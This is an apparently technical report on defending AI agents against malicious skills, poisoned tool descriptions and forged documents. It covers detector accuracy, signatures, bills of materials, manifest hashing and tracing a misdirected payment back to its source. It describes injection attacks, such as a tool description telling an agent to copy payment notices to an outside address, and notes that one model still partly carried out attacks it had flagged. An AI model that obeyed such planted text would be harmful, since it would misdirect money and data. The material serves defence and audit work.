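The papers on SkillsMetric and SCS don't state a false-positive rate, so those two figures are calculated from the other results they report.

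SkillsMetric checks a skill without a language model by adding up five scores, for suspicious patterns, unusual statistics, data flows, unusual combinations of software libraries, and mismatches between the skill's description and its code. Chen and colleagues tested it on 16 types of attack. It caught 93% of the skills that stole data and 42% of the prompt injections. It caught none of the skills that damaged files on the host computer, because legitimate clean-up scripts use the same commands. The test included only 12 prompt injections and 11 file-damaging skills, so the percentages for those groups are rough. Detectors also generally do worse when an attacker disguises the payload.

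Chen and colleagues also ran 150 of the code attacks with Claude Opus 4.6 in a sandbox and recorded whether it mentioned a threat. Claude mentioned one in 31.6% of the attacks that used openly dangerous commands, while SkillsMetric caught 82.8% of them. For attacks that run a compiled program, Claude mentioned a threat in 84.2% and SkillsMetric caught 42.1%. This suggests that rules and a language model can each catch attacks the other misses, although Claude sometimes mentioned the threat and still carried out part of the attack.

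*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) is designed for companies that don't want to send private skills to an outside AI service, and uses a small model that runs on a local computer. Fixed analysers first collect evidence of suspicious behaviour from the skill's whole folder. The model then works out which abilities the skill's purpose should require and judges the evidence against them. Checking a skill takes about 20 to 30 seconds.

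SkillLite's recall was lowest on the real malicious skills. Ou and colleagues attribute most of its misses to behaviour that seemed to fit the skill's stated purpose. Another scanner, SkillWard, did much worse, and its recall fell from 60.7% on MalSkillBench to 7.1% on the real skills. A good score on generated attacks is therefore weak evidence that a scanner will catch attacks already in circulation. SkillLite's paper shares an author with MalSkillBench, so SkillLite's score on that benchmark isn't fully independent.

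A detector can also perform very differently when someone else tests it. MalSkills, like SCS, combines program analysis with a language model. In its developers' test, it flagged 5% of harmless skills. When Zhao and colleagues retested it, its average recall was similar, at 93.7%, but its false-positive rate was about 60%. A likely cause is that they used a different language model from the one the developers had chosen. In the developers' own results, removing the language model from the final stage raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 49%. Harder malicious skills can't explain the gap, because Zhao and colleagues took some of their samples from the MalSkills benchmark, so the two test sets overlap.

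### Why most alarms are false

A false-positive rate of 2% sounds low, but a registry contains far more harmless skills than malicious ones. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. If the other 98,223 are harmless, a detector with an illustrative recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2% would produce:

- true alarms: 0.95 × 157 ≈ 149
- false alarms: 0.02 × 98,223 ≈ 1,964.

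That is about 14 alarms for each malicious skill found, and only about 7% of the alarms are right. The detector would also miss eight malicious skills. In general, if p is the share of skills that are malicious, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate:

share of alarms that are right = rp / [rp + f(1 − p)]

Most of the measured rates give a worse result. With SkillLite's rates on real malicious skills, about 2.4% of alarms would be correct. Sentry's scanner would find nearly all of the 157 malicious skills but raise about 23,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. VirusTotal's alarms would be correct about a quarter of the time, but it would find only about 34 of the malicious skills.

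Detectors seem to have much lower false-positive rates on real registries than on their own test sets. *MalSkills* flagged 620 of 150,108 skills, and its developers confirmed 400 (65%) as malicious. Zhao and colleagues flagged 2,473 of 66,157 ClawHub skills and confirmed 627 (25%). If the unconfirmed skills were harmless, the false-positive rates were about 0.15% and 2.8%. The harmless skills in the test sets were mostly popular ones, which probably do more things that look suspicious than the average listed skill. The scans didn't measure how many malicious skills the detectors missed.

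How often a detector's alarms are right also depends on the share of skills that are malicious. At least 0.95% of the skills in Zhao and colleagues' collection were malicious, about six times the share Liu and colleagues found, and two publishers supplied 88% of the malicious ones. At that share, the illustrative detector's alarms would be right about 31% of the time instead of 7%. The same detector's alarms are more likely to be right during a large campaign than when few malicious skills are being published.

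### One company's scan and the effect of an allowlist

A company that scans its own skills faces the same problem on a smaller scale. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a scan at Workloft, a company that runs a group of agents. On November 2, Alfred and Bob reported running NVIDIA's SkillSpector, with its optional language model turned off, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files, including some that Workloft had not installed.

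The scan produced 276 findings rated high or critical. Alfred and Bob read them all and judged 269 to be false positives. The other seven were risky settings or practices, such as an old skill that read a file of passwords directly, but none was malicious. Many false positives came from documentation and test files. Some came from skills that quoted a typical prompt injection to warn the agent about it.

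The share of findings that were accurate (2.5%) isn't directly comparable with the 7% in the registry example, because one skill can have many findings and an accurate finding doesn't necessarily indicate an attack. At Liu and colleagues' rate, a random sample of 107 skills would contain 0.17 malicious ones on average, so finding none isn't surprising.

Alfred and Bob then planted 10 malicious skills, and a rule that blocked anything with a high or critical finding stopped nine. With only 10 samples, the rule's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The same rule would have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless items. Alfred and Bob therefore treat a block as a reason for a person to review the item, not as proof that it is malicious.

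Workloft's nightly scan sends an alert only for findings that nobody has reviewed. An allowlist of approved skills similarly prevents repeat alerts. Suppose the furniture maker has 50 skills and adds four a month. If the scanner flags 38% of harmless skills, as it did at Workloft, the first scan would flag about 19. The scanner would flag the same 19 every night unless the company kept an allowlist, in which case an engineer would review them once and then review about three new ones every two months.

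If the company limits its allowlist to skills from publishers it knows, the scanner will raise few enough alarms for someone to read each one properly, which nobody could do with thousands of alarms from a whole registry. An even larger share of those alarms will be false, because malicious skills should be rarer among the candidates. The allowlist also blocks any skill that isn't on it, even if the scanner finds nothing wrong. The main risk is a mistaken approval, which would suppress later warnings about the same skill.

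### What a publisher's signature proves

Registries and companies can also check where a skill came from. A publisher signs a skill by using a private key to compute a signature from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. To identify the signer, the user also needs a trustworthy record that links the key to a name.

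A valid signature doesn't show that a skill's instructions are safe, because the author of a malicious invoice skill can sign it too. Signatures would have done little against the ClawHavoc skills that attackers published under their own accounts. Signatures could help more against lookalikes. If the furniture maker's software had already recorded the real publisher's key, it could reject a copy signed with a different key, however similar the name.

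*INTERSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of signed manifests for skills and tools. A skill's manifest lists its distributor, the agent that holds it, the permissions it needs, what it enables the agent to do, and a digest, or fingerprint, of its code package. A tool's manifest has the server's address and a digest of the tool's interface instead. The distributor or tool provider signs the manifest, and a central registry can add its own endorsement.

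When another agent or a registry looks up an agent's skills and tools, it makes four checks:

1. The distributor's or provider's signature is valid, as is any endorsement.
2. The manifest names the agent that presents it, so another agent can't reuse a copy.
3. The permissions it requires are within the limits set for that agent.
4. The manifest hasn't expired, and nobody has revoked it.

Unlike an ordinary signature, the third check would reject an invoice skill that declares a need for network access if the agent has no permission to use the network. But a skill can misuse permissions it legitimately needs. If the invoice skill is allowed to send e-mail, the check can't establish whether it will send the invoice to the right person.

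Checking signatures would prevent attacks like ClawHavoc, as Zou and colleagues claim, only if the registry refused to endorse malicious publishers or users accepted only publishers they already trusted. A tool's digest covers only its interface, so the mail firm could change what its server does with messages without changing the digest. A skill's digest would have to cover SKILL.md as well as its scripts, or someone could change the instructions without invalidating the signature. The paper is a design proposal and leaves proofs, performance tests and experience from real use to later papers.

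Operators can't assume that a registry verifies signatures. ClawHub didn't require them in February 2026, according to Snyk. MCP doesn't require servers to prove their identity cryptographically. Before relying on a "signed" or "verified" badge, operators should find out whether the registry checks the signature itself, whose key it accepts, and whether the signature covers every file in the skill.

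### Why a passed check expires

The cloned Paperclip skills showed that a passed check doesn't cover later versions. A signature doesn't solve this, because the publisher can sign the new version too. A company can approve only one exact version and repeat the check when any file changes, but this also delays fixes for security flaws in the old version.

Content that a skill fetches while it runs, like money-radar's product list, is harder to check because it can change without altering a file or breaking a signature. A scan before installation can at best flag that the skill fetches instructions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that SCS may miss resources and values determined only at run time, and Ou and colleagues exclude behaviour that appears only at run time. The furniture maker could reject such skills, or save a reviewed copy of the remote text and have the skill read that instead.

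With a remote tool, the company can compare each new manifest with the approved one and review any differences. That would catch a poisoned description but not a change in the server's code.

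## What should an inventory of skills, tools and documents record?

A passed check covers only one version, so the furniture maker needs to record which version passed. It also needs to know what its agents have installed. When Zenity reported the cloned Paperclip skills, every company whose staff used skills.sh had to find out whether it had a copy. An engineer with an up-to-date inventory could have found out by searching it for the publisher's name.

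### What a software bill of materials covers

Software companies already keep inventories of this kind. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, including the parts inside each component. When a researcher finds a flaw in a library, a company can search its SBOMs to find every program that uses that library.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* sets a baseline for these lists. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it in July 2026 with 17 partners, including the German and French cybersecurity agencies. Each entry should give the component's producer, name, version, identifiers, licence and dependencies, along with a content hash and the algorithm that produced it. The licence and hash are new since the 2021 edition.

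A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Under SHA-256, a common algorithm, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one letter gives a completely different fingerprint, so two files with the same hash almost certainly have the same contents.

CISA also wants authors to say when they don't know something. This is good practice for agent inventories, because a company may know very little about a remote tool, and a blank field doesn't show whether anyone tried to find out.

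The baseline creates no legal duty, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to write an SBOM. A company that only uses an agent is therefore more likely to receive an SBOM from a supplier than to have to write one.

### What it misses in an agent

An SBOM for the invoice agent would list the host program, its software libraries and perhaps the packages that the skill's script needs. It would miss much of the text that steers the agent. If someone changed the account number for refunds in SKILL.md, the SBOM would stay the same, because every package would keep its name and version. The mail tools' descriptions come from a server each time the agent connects, so they aren't part of any program the company installed. The company also can't list the mail server's components, because it has no copy of the server's code. The SBOM would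 leave out the supplier folder because it isn't software, even though a letter in it can change where the money goes.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists similar gaps: missing fields for the model's weights, text loaded at run time such as the system prompt, and tool servers that can put instructions into the context. Chu also argues that without these fields, a company cannot detect attacks like the Postmark incident, in which a compromised mail server secretly copied outgoing e-mail to an attacker.

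That goes too far. If a company runs the mail program itself, an ordinary SBOM with hashes would show that the program had changed. If the program runs on someone else's computer and its manifest stays the same, neither the SBOM nor the extra fields would reveal the change.

### What the standards offer for AI systems

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Linee guida G7 12 maggio 2026 trasparenza componenti sistemi di IA* (2026) adds minimum elements for AI to the general ones. It groups the AI elements into seven clusters: metadata about the inventory itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. The elements are voluntary. According to *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the list is expected to change as AI develops.

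The furniture maker's mail server would fit in the cluster for the system as a whole, which covers the system's components and the flow of data to outside services. But none of the nine elements in that cluster is specifically meant to record a tool's description, a skill's instructions or the name of the person who approved them. The company could fill in all nine correctly while its agent was reading a poisoned tool description.

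Most SBOMs use one of two formats, CycloneDX or SPDX, and both have extensions for AI. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) compares how the two handle datasets. SPDX can list a dataset as a generic file or package, and CycloneDX can list it as a component of type "data", in both cases with a hash. CycloneDX can also list a revised dataset as a separate component, but Safronov and colleagues found no systematic way in either format to show how one version led to the next. The furniture maker could use either format to record the supplier folder as it stood on one day, but would have to keep the folder's history elsewhere.

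Some AI inventory proposals, despite their names, do not cover the skills, tools and documents an agent uses. TAIBOM links signed records of training data, code and model weights, so it helps trace how a model was made, but not which documents an agent later reads. In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) extended CycloneDX 1.5 with fields for models, training data and outputs, and tested the result in a simulated research environment. In *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs*, Radanliev, Maple and colleagues (2026) use "agentic" to mean that software agents compile the inventory, not that it lists an agent's skills and tools.

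### Three proposals for agents

Three other proposals come closer to what the furniture maker needs. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines an Agent Skill Bill of Materials (ASBOM), which lists an agent's skills and everything they depend on. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) defines a Semantic MCP-BOM, which describes what a tool server offers to an agent. Chu proposes an Agent Bill of Materials (ABOM) for the whole agent, including its model and system prompt.

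| | ASBOM | Semantic MCP-BOM | ABOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, version and format of each skill | Identity of the server, names of its tools | Name and version of the model and of each tool or server |
| Content | Hash of the skill | Full tool descriptions and input schemas | Hashes of the system prompt and of each tool's program or manifest |
| Permissions | Capabilities the skill declares | Which tools read protected data, which can send it out, and which parameters are risky | Whether a tool can read, write or execute |
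| Dependencies | Other skills, with exact versions | No separate field | Software packages, as in an SBOM |
| Review | Trust score, known vulnerabilities and analysis findings | Validation rules, policy checks and support for audit logs | Date of the last security review (optional) |
| Document folders | No field | No field | No field, although it can record the agent's initial memory |
| Status | Working software | Working software, tested on six servers built for the study | Specification with a program that checks a file's format |

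The Semantic MCP-BOM is the most useful of the three for spotting a changed tool description because it keeps the text, so a reviewer can see what changed. The ASBOM is better for tracing dependencies. If the invoice skill relies on a PDF skill that turns out to be malicious, the company can follow the recorded links back to every skill that uses the PDF skill. In the Paperclip campaign, this would have helped find the skills that contained no harmful command themselves but sent the agent to another skill that did.

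Of the three proposals, only Chu's requires a field for the model. The model belongs in the inventory because a review of a skill done with one model may not hold for another. An operator can't compute a hash of a commercial model's weights, so Chu suggests that the provider issue a certificate tying the model's name to a particular version. Providers would have to agree to do this.

None of the three has a field for the employee who looks after an entry or the one who approved it. By contrast, the inventory table in Trent's practitioner's guide, *How to Keep the AI Agent Skills Inventory Honest* (2026), has columns for a named owner, who may change the skill, the source and hash, the allowed tools and data, and the date of the last review. Trent would remove any skill without an owner.

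### How far anyone has tested them

Bhardwaj's software, SkillFortify, has one command that writes an ASBOM in CycloneDX format and another that records the exact versions and hashes of the installed skills. The paper emphasizes results on how well SkillFortify detects malicious skills and how fast it finds compatible versions, which took a median of 27 milliseconds with 1,000 nodes. These results don't show whether an ASBOM is complete.

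The paper also states that its formal guarantees cover code, configuration and metadata, but not how a model will interpret a skill's prose. A skill could therefore declare its capabilities accurately and still contain harmful instructions.

The ASBOM's trust score needs particular care. SkillFortify rates a skill from 0 to 1 on its provenance, its behaviour under analysis, its use by the community and its history of security problems, then combines the ratings:

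score = 0.3 × provenance + 0.3 × behaviour + 0.2 × community + 0.2 × history

Under the paper's thresholds, a skill that an anonymous author published this morning can count as "community verified" before anyone has used it. It is rated 0 for having no signature and 0 for having no users, but 1 because the analyser finds nothing wrong and 1 because there are no past incidents. These ratings give a score of 0.5, which falls in the "community verified" range.

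The score also halves about every 69 days if the author doesn't update the skill. The score of an invoice skill that works well and needs no changes would keep falling, while a malicious update would reset the decay. The furniture maker would do better to record the facts behind the score instead of the score itself.

Hao and Tan tested whether their inventory reveals weaknesses. They built an ordinary and a more secure version of each of three tool servers, for e-mail, documents and cryptocurrency, and looked for four kinds of weakness, such as instructions hidden in tool descriptions and recipient fields that accept any address. The full semantic inventory revealed all 12 weaknesses, while inventories containing only component names or only input schemas revealed none.

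The contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rules for finding the weaknesses use fields that the smaller inventories lack, so those inventories were bound to fail. The full inventory raised false alarms in nine of the 12 cases without a weakness. Its F1 score, which combines the share of weaknesses found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.727, compared with 0.667 for a program that raised an alarm every time.

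They also used the inventory to estimate how much risk remained after the servers had been made more secure:

residual risk = exposure × (1 − control coverage)

Exposure is a count of sensitive features, using weights the researchers set by hand, and control coverage is the share of those features that safeguards cover. For the e-mail server, exposure stayed at 14 while coverage rose from 0.25 to 0.70, so residual risk fell from 10.5 to 4.2.

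In separate attack tests, the rate of successful attacks fell for the e-mail and cryptocurrency servers. For the document server, the rate rose from 8.3% to 25.0%, even though its residual risk score had fallen from 15.75 to 5.40. The rise could be chance, since only 36 runs are listed for each workflow, but it is a good reason not to treat a lower risk score as proof that a server is safer.

Chu's proposal is the least developed. It includes a machine-readable schema, a program that checks files against the schema, and 12 tests of that program, but no tool that compiles the inventory from a working agent.

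### An inventory for the invoice agent

The furniture maker doesn't have to wait for a standard. Trent thinks a single team with fewer than ten skills can manage with a table, a repository and a checklist. The company's table might look like the example below, in which the details are invented and the hashes are shortened.

| Field | Invoice skill | Mail tool server | Supplier folder |
|---|---|---|---|
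| Owner | Accounts manager | IT engineer | Purchasing manager |
| Origin | Author's public repository, copied to the company's own | Mail firm's web address | Company file server |
| Version or commit | Commit 8c1d40e | Manifest of November 2; version of the server's code unknown | Snapshot of November 2 |
| Content hash | 5b7e… for the whole folder | 91ac… for all three manifests, plus one hash per tool | d20f… for the list of files, plus one hash per file |
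| Permissions | Read invoices and run the account checker; no network access | Search, read and send mail from the accounts mailbox | The agent can read; purchasing staff can add and change files |
| Approver | Finance director | Head of IT | Finance director, for contracts and the rules on who may add files |
| Review date | November 3, 2026 | November 3, 2026 | November 4, 2026 |

The skill's hash has to cover every file in its folder. The company can hash each file, sort the file names and their hashes into a list, and then hash the list. Any edit to SKILL.md or the script changes the final hash, and so does adding, deleting or renaming a file.

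The approver should be someone other than the skill's author, as Trent recommends, so that a second person has read the skill. The permissions column records what each source is allowed to do. It doesn't stop the skill's script from using the network, so the company also has to enforce any network restriction where the script runs.

To complete the inventory, the company would add entries for the model, the system prompt, its own payment tool and the host program. It could copy the list of the host's software components from an ordinary SBOM.

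### How a stored hash reveals a changed description

Suppose the mail firm, or someone who has broken into its server, adds a sentence to the description of the tool that sends mail. The sentence claims that company policy requires a copy of every payment notice to go to an outside address. The next time an engineer's program requests the list of tools, it hashes each manifest and compares the hashes with the inventory.

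| Tool | Approved hash | Current hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search mail | 7d31… | 7d31… | Same |
| Read mail | e80b… | e80b… | Same |
| Send mail | 4fa2… | c96e… | Changed |

A single hash for all three manifests would also have changed, but it wouldn't have shown which tool's manifest was different. Even the separate hash doesn't show what changed or whether the change is harmful. If the mail firm had only corrected a spelling mistake, the table would look the same. The company should therefore keep the approved text as well as its hash, so the engineer can compare the two versions and find the new sentence.

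If a server sends the same manifest with its fields in a different order, the hash of the raw text changes. The program should therefore first put the fields in a fixed order, as Bhardwaj's software does when it writes its own files. It should also hash everything the host passes to the model, including optional hints such as "read-only".

Workloft, the company whose skill scan produced mostly false positives, now makes this comparison every day. *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a program that requests the tool list from every server it can reach, stores a SHA-256 hash of each approved tool, and reports tools that are new, changed or missing. The program detected both stages of a simulated attack in which a harmless tool later changed.

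The same program searches descriptions for suspicious text. It flagged all 20 poisoned tools that the team had planted and none of the 42 real ones. It may catch a smaller share of poisoned tools made by others. With only 42 real tools tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7%.

A daily comparison can also catch changes late or miss them. Workloft's scan runs at 4 a.m., so a description that changed at 5 a.m. could affect agents for 23 hours before anyone heard about it, and the scan would miss a change that someone reversed before the next run. Workloft's scan also only sends an alert by default. It would be safer for the host to compare the hashes whenever it loads the tools and to block any tool that doesn't match. Blocking a tool could delay a payment by the furniture maker's agent, but that is probably better than sending the money to the wrong recipient.

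### Finding everything that belongs in the inventory

An inventory made from memory will miss skills that employees installed without telling anyone. The company can search its computers for them, but it needs to know which folders to check. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of 11 coding agents, found that nine support skills. Six of those accept a shared standard folder, but several products also have their own folders, both in the user's home directory and in each project. A scan of only Claude Code's folders would miss a skill installed for Gemini CLI.

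One installation can also bring in several sources. In Claude Code, according to *@skills* (2026), a plugin can contain skills, tool servers, subordinate agents and hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points). Codex automatically installs tool servers that a skill lists as dependencies. The inventory should list each source separately and record what brought it in, because an employee who approved one skill may not know that a tool server came with it.

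Configuration files can be wrong about what a server offers. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes a server for the business platform ServiceNow whose configuration lists 93 tools. Eleven of those tools don't exist in the code, and the server adds one that isn't listed, so an agent sees 83. The program should therefore also query the running server for its tools.

The inventory scan should also query servers with the agent's own account where possible, since some respond only after a login. Five of Workloft's servers rejected the automatic scan for this reason, and the team can check them only from a logged-in session.

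Some skills aren't stored on the user's computer. *Taxi* (2026), a system for analysing agents, delivers its skills through a tool server. When someone edits a SKILL.md file there, the next request returns the new text without reinstallation. A search of the user's folders wouldn't find such a skill, so the company has to request the text from the server and hash it.

The scanning program also affects what the inventory lists. Radanliev and colleagues point to studies in which SBOM generators produced different lists from the same software. If the company changes its scanner, some entries may appear or vanish even though nothing on its computers has changed. This is a reason to record the scanner's name and version, which both CISA and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group include in their lists.

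### Keeping entries current

A company can control most changes to skills by keeping its own copies. An employee proposes a new version in the company's repository, and a reviewer reads the differences before the agents receive it. Trent advises companies to pin each skill to a specific commit, tag or hash and never to install whatever version is latest. A commit or hash is safer than a tag, because a repository's owner can move a tag to different files.

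A lockfile applies this to a whole set of skills. It lists the exact version and hash of each one, so the installer can refuse any files that don't match. Bhardwaj's lockfile also records which capabilities the company allows and when the lockfile was created. Two lockfiles for the same skills could differ only in their creation time, so an engineer should compare the versions and hashes instead of the complete files. Bhardwaj also describes MCPShield, which keeps a similar file of hashes for tool server configurations.

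A lockfile mismatch can come from an attack or from an honest author's update. It alerts the owner to a change that would otherwise go unnoticed, so the owner can decide whether to accept it.

The scan and the repository are most useful together, because comparing them reveals installed skills that the company never approved, as well as approved skills that the scan didn't find and that may no longer have any users. Trent suggests removing unused skills every quarter and logging each addition, change and removal with its hash, source and approver. That log would let the company identify which version of a skill it had on the day of a bad payment. The company would also need a record of the run, such as the one Xia and colleagues propose, to find out whether the agent used the skill for that payment.

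### What a matching hash leaves open

A stored hash can't show that a source was already bad when the company recorded it. Alfred and Bob acknowledge that their own scan has this limit, and most of the malicious tool servers that OX Security tracked were probably bad from the start. The inventory's value therefore depends on how well someone reviewed each entry before storing its hash.

With a remote server, the hash covers only the manifest, so it would still match if the mail firm changed the server's code. A version number wouldn't reliably reveal the change either, because the mail firm reports it. If the firm published its program, the company could run a pinned copy on its own computers and hash that. Otherwise, the contract could require the firm to give notice of code changes, which would help if the firm was honest but not if an intruder changed the code.

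The supplier folder has the opposite problem, because its hash changes constantly. Suppose staff add 30 documents a day and a proper check takes five minutes each. Someone would spend two and a half hours a day approving letters and price lists, and would probably soon stop reading them carefully. Setting an alarm for changes to the folder's hash would be no better, since it would go off every day.

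The company can separate the few documents that should rarely change from the many that arrive each day. Signed contracts and the list of approved bank accounts would go in a folder that only two people can edit, and the inventory would record a hash and an approver for each file. If a contract's hash changed, someone would have to explain why. For ordinary letters, the company would approve the rules on who may add them, and the inventory would record each letter's date, its sender and the person who filed it.

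The hashes of ordinary letters are still useful because exact copies have the same hash. The search program could drop a second copy of the forged letter about Northfield's bank details, although a forger could defeat this by changing one word. The inventory would also list the letter as unreviewed, but the agent might rely on it anyway. The payment tool should therefore enforce a rule that account numbers come only from the approved list.

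## How can an operator tell which source shaped an action?

Suppose the furniture maker's agent sends Northfield's money to the wrong account. The company's inventory lists the skills, tools and folders the agent could have used, but not which of them changed the payee. To find out, the company needs a record of the run and often an experiment.

### Four facts that a log can confuse

A log entry that reads only "invoice skill" could mean that the company installed the skill, the host showed its description to the model, the model selected it and received its instructions, or the skill changed what the agent did. The same four distinctions apply to documents.

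| Fact | Invoice skill | Letter about bank details | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed or available | The folder is on the agent's computer | Someone saved the letter in the supplier folder | Inventory |
| Shown to the model | The description is in the system prompt | A search returned a passage from it | Host's record of the context |
| Selected or loaded | The model called for SKILL.md | The agent opened the whole letter | Host's record of calls and results |
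| Changed the action | The agent would have acted differently without it | The agent would have paid another account without it | Inference |

The host can directly record when it finds a folder, assembles the context or loads a file, because it performs those steps itself. It can't directly record which text influenced a decision, because that happens inside the model and no event marks it. Any text in the context may affect the decision, and so may the model's training.

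A source the model never selected can also change an action, as the poisoned currency converter did. Conversely, an agent can load a skill and then ignore it.

The agent's explanation of why it chose the account is weak evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) class a model's stated reasons as self-reports in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing agents. They point out that a model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a memory it never mentions.

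### The run-level Skill-BOM

Xia and colleagues propose a record of the skills in a single run, which they call a Runtime Skill Bill of Materials, or Skill-BOM. It would give each skill's identity, source and version, along with four kinds of event. For the wrong payment, these might be:

- **Exposure:** the host showed the model the descriptions of the invoice skill and a PDF skill.
- **Selection:** the model chose the invoice skill.
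- **Activation:** the host loaded the invoice skill's instructions from commit 8c1d40e.
- **Exclusion:** the host left out an engineer's personal copy of the invoice skill, because the project folder had one with the same name.

The record would also link each permission decision to the action it allowed, and show when one skill loaded another. The host could write the record during the run, or an investigator could assemble it later from separate logs if they use the same identifiers for runs and skills.

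The complete Skill-BOM is still a proposal, but many of its parts exist. Snowflake's Cortex Agents record the selected skill, its input and its result, and other systems store hashes of skill files.

Xia and colleagues compared the documentation of eight agent systems in October 2026. GitHub Copilot CLI links skill use, permission decisions and tool results, as do Claude Code and Codex if the operator configures their telemetry. The other five systems document only some of these links. Copilot also keeps the text of the loaded skill, but the event formats for Claude Code and Codex record the skill's name but not its revision. A company that had installed one of the cloned Paperclip skills might therefore see that an agent used it, but not whether it was the harmless version or the malicious one. Adding the skill folder's hash to every run record would solve this.

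One researcher assigned these ratings based on what the vendors document. Even a complete Skill-BOM would cover only the first three facts, because Xia and colleagues say its links show association, not cause.

### How to build a provenance graph

A provenance graph covers every kind of source, including documents and tools. Its nodes are pieces of content, such as a letter or an account number, and events, such as a search or a payment call. Its edges show how the nodes relate. Wang and colleagues define nine relations, six of which matter most for the payment.

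| Relation | What it means | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The host supplied this content to this step | Host's log |
| Generate | This step produced this content | Host's log |
| Derive | This content is a copy, summary or other transformation of that content | Comparing the two |
| Trigger | This step would not have happened without that content or event | Host's log if the host started the step automatically, otherwise a re-run |
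| Depend-on | This step would have had different arguments without that content | Re-run or a similar test |
| Support | This content justifies that claim or action | A judgement by a person or model |

An investigator can build the graph from a log in four steps:

1. Split each log entry into separate nodes for the call, its arguments and its output.
2. Add the "use" and "generate" edges from the host's records.
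3. Look for values in the arguments that also appear in earlier content, and add "derive" edges where one seems to come from the other.
4. Label each edge as recorded by the host, inferred later or claimed by the agent.

The labels matter because the finished graph can put a "use" edge that is certain next to a "support" edge that is one reviewer's opinion.

AgentTrails, a prototype described by Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, automates much of this. It works on ordinary logs after the run, so the operator doesn't have to modify the agent. It first extracts identifiers, such as file names and web addresses, from each tool's output. It then links an earlier output e to a later call c if they share an identifier:

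K(e) ∩ refs(c) ≠ ∅

K(e) is the set of identifiers found in the output, and refs(c) is the set of references in the call's arguments. Looser matches, such as shared search terms, become candidates. A language model can then propose changes to the graph, but the program rejects any that break the order of events or refer to nodes that don't exist. Exact matches, candidates and the model's edits can still be told apart.

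Wu and colleagues demonstrated AgentTrails on a physics problem and a gene analysis. In the physics example, the graph showed several quantities feeding into one constant, which later calculations reused. The researchers also marked 234 dependencies by hand in 10 logs to test the program against. They call the first results promising but give no accuracy figures, and the full evaluation is still under way.

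### Tracing the wrong payment to a letter

Suppose the agent paid an account ending in 3307. The investigator starts with the payee argument and works backwards:

1. The host's log contains the payment call, with the full account number as an argument.
2. The clerk's request contains no account number, and the signed contract gives one ending in 8114.
3. The only earlier text with the paid account number is a passage returned by the folder search.
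4. The passage came from a letter headed "Our bank details have changed".
5. The folder's records show that a purchasing assistant saved the letter two days earlier, from an e-mail sent by an address that Northfield doesn't use.

The last step depends on records from outside the run, so a perfect log of the agent's activity would end at the letter.

The match between the numbers is already strong evidence. A UK account number has eight digits, so a random guess would match the letter's number once in 100 million tries. Many decisions don't leave such a trace. If the agent had wrongly approved an inflated invoice, an operator couldn't trace the word "approved" to a particular document.

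The graph also splits the question "what caused the payment?" into separate questions. The clerk's request triggered the payment, and the account number came from the letter. But the letter did not support paying that account, because nobody had confirmed the change with Northfield.

### Running the step again without the letter

The match doesn't show why the agent chose the letter's account over the contract's. To investigate, the company can restore the context from just before the payment, remove one source and run the step again. It needs the same model version and settings, and a dummy payment tool that records the request without sending money. It should repeat each test because a model can give different answers to the same text. The table shows invented results for 20 runs of each version of the context.

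| Context | Pays the letter's account | Pays the contract's account | Asks the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| Without the letter | 0 | 17 | 3 |
| Without the invoice skill's instructions | 4 | 12 | 4 |

Removing the letter prevented all 18 wrong payments, which shows that the choice of payee depended on it. Removing the skill's instructions prevented 14 of them, so the skill mattered too, perhaps because one of its steps was to use the most recent bank details. Since 14 of the payments depended on both sources, the company can't divide the blame between them into shares that add up to 100%.

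The test would not prove that the letter was forged, since a genuine change of account would have given the same results. It also can't establish with certainty what happened in the original run, because it only estimates what the model tends to do in that context.

If removing the letter had changed nothing, the letter could still have mattered. The folder might contain a second copy, or the agent might have saved the number in its memory. Either source could then produce the wrong payment on its own, so the investigator would have to remove both. The agent might also have written "use Northfield's new account" in its plan before the payment step. That sentence would stay in the context after the letter was removed, so the investigator would have to restart the run from before the search. The comparison would then be less exact, because later steps could differ for reasons unrelated to the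 letter.

Such tests soon require many runs. With eight sources and 20 runs per test, removing one source at a time takes 160 runs, and removing every possible pair takes another 560. It makes sense to start with the sources that contain the account number or tell the agent how to choose one. The provenance-sensitivity audit also removed text from the context, but its purpose was to measure patterns over many tasks rather than to explain one payment.

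Wang and colleagues conclude that operators who need to explain actions should spend their budget on being able to replay runs rather than on more detailed logs. That seems right, because even a log of every token would record only what the model read and wrote.

### What the benchmarks cover

None of the 25 benchmark entries in Wang and colleagues' catalogue tests the whole chain from evidence and tool outputs, through memory and intermediate claims, to the final action and any repair. Some test one part. For example, AgenTracer replays runs with altered steps to identify which agent and step caused a failure. TaintBench tests whether a tracing method can follow untrusted content after a model has summarized or reworded it.

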